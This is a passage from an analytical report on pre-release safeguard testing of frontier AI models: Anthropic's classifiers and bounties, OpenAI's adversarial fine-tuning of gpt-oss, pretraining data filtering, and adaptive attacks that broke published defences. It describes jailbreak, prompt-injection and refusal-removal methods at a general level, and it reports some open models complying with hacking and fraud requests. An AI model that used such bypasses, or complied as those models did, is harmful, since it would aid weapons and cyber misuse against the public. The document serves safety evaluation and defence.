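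Participants spent more than 3,000 hours by a cautious estimate (the central estimate was 4,720) and submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues counted none of the reports as answering all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports combined.

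One reported attack at first appeared to succeed completely, because a fault in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair for research on classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed, and a release decision has to count both kinds of failure.

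The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons only. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the model with its refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were on. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version that covered the whole CBRN range blocked noticeably more harmless traffic, with a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

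Testing with a fixed set of prompts doesn't show what attackers can do when they change tactics after a failure. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work over a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It later estimated that each had spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

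The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have fixed them. However, the seven-day limit made the demonstration harder for participants.

### The version that customers received

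Anthropic did not launch Opus 4 with any of these classifiers. It says the ones it deployed were smaller and that it had aimed for fewer false positives, so they might be easier to beat. The public had attacked classifiers for chemical weapons, but the launch classifiers covered only biological weapons. The threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Much of the numerical evidence for the release candidate came from automated tests. The candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of earlier attacks that had drawn harmful detail from a model, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had survived the bounty. It also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. These results show that the new classifiers were no less effective than the prototype's against known attacks, but they cannot show how well the classifiers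 would resist an adaptive attack.

Anthropic ran a new bounty before launch, with the ASL-3 classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it had a remedy for each. It did not say in the safeguards report how many people took part in the bounty or for how long.

The rest of the case depends on what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past traffic for successful attacks. The bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch public forums and black markets. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vets them by hand. The company allows one to ten days for simple repairs and weeks or months for deeper flaws.

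An experiment on old red-team data supports the claim that safeguards can be repaired quickly. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, though deploying one could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The later attackers were not trying to beat the repaired classifier, and attackers who were would probably succeed more often.

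Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the model less useful. In a small trial, 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience planned how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result. Later research supports this warning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of jailbreak and to 49% under another.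 They expected attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### One day in five to ten

The safeguards report contains one forecast that comes close to serving as a pass mark. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year.

In the previous section's toy calculation, the unprotected model added 800 units of harm a year and the limit was 100. If safeguards failed completely on one day in ten and worked perfectly on the rest, the harm would be 80 units. If they failed on one day in five, it would be 160. The range that Anthropic found acceptable would therefore include levels of harm both below and above the imaginary company's limit.

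Anthropic replies, with good reason, that an attacker who needs help over several months gains much less from a model that is only occasionally open to misuse. But this reply fails if the attacker can ask the important questions in a single day, a case Anthropic set aside.

The hours recorded in the public demonstration should be interpreted with similar care. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, which is a short delay in a project that lasts months. Most amateurs would have to rely on a published jailbreak, so the argument for the safeguards depends heavily on Anthropic noticing such jailbreaks and fixing the classifiers quickly.

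### What the government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked several versions of the classifiers on models including Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had unusually extensive access. They received versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the design of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, and the exact content rules. They could also see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt, and at critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers.

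The testers found several ways past the classifiers, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched weaknesses in the early versions, including one that let an attacker avoid detection entirely. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that exposed a design flaw, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to remove that whole class of weakness. The testers later built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by repeatedly improving it.

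These findings are good evidence that outside testers with inside knowledge can improve safeguards. They reveal less about the decision to release Opus 4, because Anthropic does not date each discovery or say which fixes it had finished by 22 May. Almost all the public detail also comes from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to concrete improvements, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the arrangement as voluntary.

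### What the 2026 successor changed

Opus 4 launched with separate classifiers for requests and answers. In further bounty tests of this design, Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. This was harder to bypass but needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

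Their final system begins with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and watches every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of them to a full classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block the answer. All four designs faced eight CBRN questions:

| Design | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks that answered more than five questions | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
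|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the first design. Nobody found one against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, with a top prize of $35,000 on offer. The final system uses about one fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs.

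The evidence for greater strength is weaker. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about one universal jailbreak, so the bounty could easily have found none by luck. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Later tests by outsiders nevertheless suggest real progress. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved across the industry, though it could still bypass them in every system it tested. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 against Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model with much stricter classifiers.

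### Was this a real gate?

The rule changed what Anthropic did before launch. Sharma and colleagues say they developed the classifiers as part of the company's commitments under its policy. By the time Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had also set up a bounty, a vetting process and a way to repair the classifiers, and it had accepted higher running costs and the annoyance of some biologists. A company with no such rule could have launched the same model with refusal training alone.

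It is much less clear that the rule could have stopped the launch. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, chose most of the tests and judged the results. Its reports do not mention any finding that delayed Opus 4, or any result that would have. The public demonstration had produced a universal jailbreak three months earlier, and the tests before launch produced more jailbreaks, but under Anthropic's reading of the standard, these were faults to repair and did not amount to failing it.

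Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that safeguards will always have weaknesses, and that a company learns to fix them by running the system. It points out that the policy calls for risk management that is "proportional" and "iterative", and that the policy's provisions on monitoring and repair make sense only if defences sometimes fail. Anthropic promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year, and to investigate and correct any significant weakening of its argument within 30 days. It also published a redacted version of the argument, which showed outsiders that the largest tests were on different classifiers. Anthropic could still have stated in advance how much risk it would accept, as the company in the AI Security Institute's worked example does, without claiming to know the risk precisely.

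Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude 4 You* reports that, in a six-hour test, FAR.AI discovered a simple universal jailbreak that Anthropic had missed. The fastest successful participant in the public demonstration needed 33 hours. FAR.AI's result suggests that the "significant obstacles" were lower for experts than Anthropic's figures implied, though one skilled team's success does not prove that amateurs could do the same.

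Anthropic was also criticized for changing its commitments. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The change affected protection against model theft, not the deployment standard, but it showed that the company could adjust its requirements just before it had to meet them. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in 2026. A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken that commitment, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3. A precautionary label can thus bring in strong safeguards early but leave it unclear which of the policy's other obligations apply.

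No outside body had the power to settle such questions. CAISI and the AI Security Institute could report weaknesses, but their work was voluntary and Anthropic made the decision. A year later, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that governments still had largely not built systems for reviewing AI like those they have for medicines and cars.

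## gpt-oss: testing a model whose safeguards users can remove

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 depended on what the company could still do after launch, such as repairing its classifiers or banning an account. OpenAI gave up those options on 5 August 2025, when it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single high-end graphics chip. Anyone who downloads it can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release.

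Counting refusals therefore reveals little about how safe an open-weight model is. Developers had often tested safety this way, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it covers only the released version, when attackers can make their own. In their study, which OpenAI carried out before the launch, the researchers assumed that the safeguards would fail and examined how dangerous the model would then be. This capability evaluation was more demanding than usual because attackers can give the model new abilities as well as remove its refusals. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible before measuring it.

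### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The AI Security Institute's worked example uses a far weaker attacker, an amateur with less than $30,000. Assuming a stronger attacker makes sense for gpt-oss because a single capable group could retrain the model and publish the result for amateurs to download.

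The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold for it.

The team had two questions to answer. The first was whether a retrained gpt-oss reached "High", a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The second question was whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than models people could already download, so the team also compared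 it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model knew a great deal but was weaker at finding out why an experiment had gone wrong:

| Test | What the model has to do | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
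| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for OpenAI's higher baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

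The retrained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, in which the model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, the version retrained for hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general problems such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but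 on a live network they would probably attract attention.

### The reviewers and the unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that the model could not have seen online.

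METR (2025) explains that OpenAI would consider reviewers' recommendations only if it could carry them out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

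METR's main unresolved concern was the threshold for High. In earlier tests o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so the judgement that it was below High seemed to depend heavily on one test. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it makes such judgements through "a holistic process" and that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. OpenAI also rejected a reviewer's recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, saying this would leave a major gap. The new TroubleshootingBench results made the verdict less dependent on ProtocolQA, because both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss fell short of the experts on that test too.

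OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In principle, this release test was more definite than the one for Opus 4, because the model would have failed if it had reached High after retraining. But outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to High, or which scores would have stopped the release.

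### Will a later attacker do better?

OpenAI tested one attack in the summer of 2025, but people can keep the model for as long as they like. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a later attacker might do better in several ways. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and didn't try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

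METR points to another gap: OpenAI's threat model excluded the case where a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the improved version, which other people could adapt further. The hacking result may be fragile as well, because better software around the model might correct its poor time management or clumsy use of tools without teaching it anything about hacking.

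OpenAI had answers to much of this. Its team used the company's own best training methods, which few outsiders could have matched at the time. The model had already been trained extensively, so the team expected it to have little hidden ability. None of the several other methods they tried raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help.

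The team had only indirect evidence about the missing documents. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets that gpt-oss was trained on. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for ordinary biology, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed outright. The comparison also suggests that halving the data did little to make gpt-oss safer.

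These answers were fairly convincing in August 2025 but become less so as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. In late 2026, the public's protection from a retrained gpt-oss is probably that an attacker would rather start from one of the stronger open-weight models released since. OpenAI can take little comfort from this, because it means the danger has moved to other models.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

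According to the marginal risk argument, a release does little harm if people can already download something equally dangerous. Wallace and colleagues gave this argument more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after releasing the weights. On most biology tests, they found an existing open-weight model that scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available, but not a significant amount.

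The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. If an unretrained rival scored as well as the retrained gpt-oss, it was probably at least as dangerous.

The baseline changed during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss had not become any safer. A developer whose model fails this comparison could wait for a rival to release a similar model and then pass.

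Small increases in danger can also add up to a large one if developers use the argument repeatedly. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the best available model on a 100-point test of dangerous ability, and every developer considers 3 points insignificant. After ten releases, the best available model scores 30 points higher.

Wallace and colleagues anticipate this problem and reply that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. For gpt-oss, the absolute limit was the High threshold. The reply is sound if the limit doesn't change and the developer respects it even after rivals have passed it. The second condition will be hard to meet, because a company whose model reaches High can argue that withholding it achieves nothing when an equally dangerous model is already public. (A similar argument applies to closed models when a jailbreak produces only what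 other available models would provide.) The team expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. Safe releases would then need new methods, such as safeguards that survive retraining.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

The most direct approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with documents on hazardous biology filtered out. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, between 8 and 9% of the total. The team then asked the models harmless questions about knowledge related to biological threats.

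The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering with both the blocklist and a classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

To test whether the models could relearn what had been filtered out, the team retrained them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, where each step is one small adjustment to the model. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best of the older methods. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the older safeguards.

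The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At the price of $5 per chip-hour used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), that would cost about $170. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend several thousand times as much. A larger model would cost more to retrain, and money alone does not produce more relevant text, but the experiment does not show how well filtering would hold up against an attacker with that budget. The same study gives the cost of a single retraining run against its own filtered models as about $50, and calls the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem in AI safety".

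Another weakness of filtering is that the models made good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine. The team point out that the attacker could also use the search engine directly, so the model might add little. They had some success in stopping the models from using the passages with "circuit breaking", extra training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

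Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a stronger result in *DETER* by combining filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they made the model worse at predicting some of the documents that the filter had removed. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, suppression raised the amount of text needed more than 20-fold compared with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3-fold in a model one ninth as large.

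The defence was still weak in absolute terms, because an attacker needed only about 2 million tokens to overcome it, roughly the text of 15 or 20 books. The growth with model size is more encouraging, if it continues in models a hundred times larger. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, though far less than its knowledge of medicine.

Results depend heavily on how researchers measure resistance. Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of retraining, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to about 300 million. The two teams used different subjects and model sizes, and one measured how well a model predicts text while the other measured how well it answers questions. *TamperBench* (2026) aims to make results comparable by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Until developers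 agree on tests of this kind, a claim that a safeguard survives retraining is a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

By mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were much more capable, but the evidence about their safety had not improved as much. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards, and so nothing comparable to OpenAI's study. This finding covers only Z.ai and does not show what DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Mistral or Meta tested before their releases.

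CAISI found the safeguards on GLM-5.2 uneven. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones.

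CAISI tested these safeguards only with prompts and did not try to remove them, so its results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. This may matter little for hacking, since the model already complied with requests to build attacks. In biology, where the model refused some requests, a retrained version could be considerably more dangerous, and only a test like OpenAI's would show how much more.

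DeepSeek's record looks worse. According to a commentary in Just Security, CAISI asked one of the company's models to help with hacking and internet fraud, and the model never refused. The commentary's author calls for action against China's AI developers, but the finding comes from CAISI's tests.

The British and American institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 while the company could still have withheld the weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to build software attacks or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

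Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI caution that the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Less than a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints, although those tests were different. A developer that judges its own model by marginal risk can now compare it with Kimi K3, so the model could pass with hacking abilities far beyond those OpenAI assessed in gpt-oss.

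## How much a search for jailbreaks can prove

OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's safeguards would fail, so it didn't have to show that they would hold. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers usually argues that its safeguards will hold, and much of its evidence is that a red team searched for ways past them and found few or none. This evidence can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on how the team searched.

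### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences and got past all of them, in most cases more than 90% of the time. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Testers face the same problem with both, even though the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

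For each defence, the team followed the original test procedure and then chose the adaptive attack it thought most likely to work. It had three kinds of automated attacker, all of which learned from the defence's responses, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. It set no tight limit on computing power, and it checked every success by hand in case an attack had only fooled the automated grader.

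| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

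For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%, for example, compared with the 96% in the table. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching stopped about 99% of the attacks in a standard collection, but failed almost completely once the attacker could adjust the attacks.

On a selection of scenarios, the human contestants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. The contestants had an advantage, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But a released model is exposed in the same way, since one person is enough to find and publish a jailbreak.

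The study is less useful for predicting how long a defence would last. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a day's computing on a cluster of chips. A safety case like the AI Security Institute's worked example only requires safeguards to delay amateurs long enough that most give up, so a defence that failed Nasr and colleagues' test could still be useful. Their automated attacker also received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service would not normally show its users. Most of the twelve defences were research prototypes, so the 90% is not a forecast for the layered safeguards on a leading commercial model. The study does show that the original figures near zero were almost no guide to how the defences would fare against a determined attacker.

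### What a fixed list can measure

Many safety tests still use a fixed list of prompts. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, is a careful example. Experienced red-teamers wrote its 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer, and a harmless counterpart for testing whether a model refuses too much.

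The harmless counterparts are valuable because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 and DeepSeek-R1 78. Claude scored 21.8 for refusing harmless requests, Gemini 1.4 and DeepSeek less than 0.1. A developer can run such a test in an afternoon and repeat it on every new version, which would be impossible with a team of experts.

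However, the red-teamers wrote their prompts in March and April 2025 and developed them against models of that time. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair to models similar to the ones they used. By the same reasoning, a later model may look safer than it is, especially if its developer has trained it on the published prompts. They keep a second set private to guard against memorised answers, but that set doesn't test how a model responds to an attacker who writes something new. Each prompt is also a single message, so the test doesn't include an attacker who reacts to a refusal.

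In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco's laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. When the requests came in fixed disguises of well-known types, fewer than 0.2% of some 47,000 attempts on each model succeeded. When a program could revise its approach after each refusal, it got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 to 11.5% of the requests and from Fable 5 to 6.1%. A release test that used only the fixed disguises would have passed both models easily.

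A fixed list of known attacks is much better at showing that a model's safeguards fail than at showing that they hold. If a model answers one of the attacks, its developer has a definite fault to repair, but a model that refuses every prompt on a list of 500 has been shown to resist only those 500.

### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

Attackers can usually try again, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use software tools. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

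If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance regardless of the target and of what had failed before, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^k$$

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent. Some targets must be harder than others, and an attacker who has already failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

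Two simple statistical models with invented parameters both fit the data. In model A, attempts succeed 7.5% of the time on 63% of targets and never on the rest. In model B, attempts succeed 7.9% of the time on 59% of targets and 0.1% of the time on the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | Independent attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
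| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

The two models are indistinguishable up to a hundred attempts. At a thousand, the attacker is stuck at 63% in model A but has reached 85% in model B. A developer that wants to claim some targets are immune has to test far beyond the point where the curve seems to flatten.

Ranking models by how often a single attack succeeds can mislead. In figures from Anthropic that Willison reproduces, attackers given one attempt succeeded 12.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 12.6% against GPT-5.1. Given a hundred attempts, they succeeded 92.0% of the time against Gemini and 87.8% against GPT-5.1.

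Gray Swan chose the attacks in this benchmark from those that had worked on several models in an earlier public competition. A hundred attempts therefore meant a hundred existing attacks, without an attacker learning from each failure. In the model's system card, its published safety report, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues to warn that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and says that determined attackers would probably do better.

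Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan. In coding tasks, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.3% on the first attempt to 10.0% within 200 attempts when the model reasoned at length before acting, and from 0.7% to 17.5% when it did not. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success as the first, the rates within 200 attempts would have been about 45% and 75%. Against the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 70.0% and 87.5% of cases, so the improvement was large.

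Later models have improved further. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduces results from another Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attackers beat Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. These results can't be compared with those for Opus 4.5, because the benchmark is different and stops at 15 attempts instead of 100.

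The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who loses an account after every few suspicious requests might get 15 tries, while one who plants a malicious instruction on a popular web page gets a new try every time an agent visits. A company that reports results should therefore say how many attempts it allowed and why it thinks a real attacker would have no more.

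### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a red team spends 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and finds none. If successes come at a constant average rate *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is $e^{-rT}$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance at 5%:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

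If a 1,000-hour search finds no jailbreaks, the rate at which they turn up could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, at least 95% of searches of this length would have found one. Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of hours searched, the rule of three.

Suppose the rate is three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. If 5,000 curious people each spend ten hours trying to break the model once it is on sale, they will put in 50,000 hours and find 150 universal jailbreaks. To show with the same confidence that they would find no more than one, the red team would have to search for 150,000 hours without success, which is roughly 75 years of full-time work for one person. No company tests for that long before a launch. The bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers, one of the largest searches of its kind, totaled a little over 3,000 recorded hours,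 which is too few to rule out a rate of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

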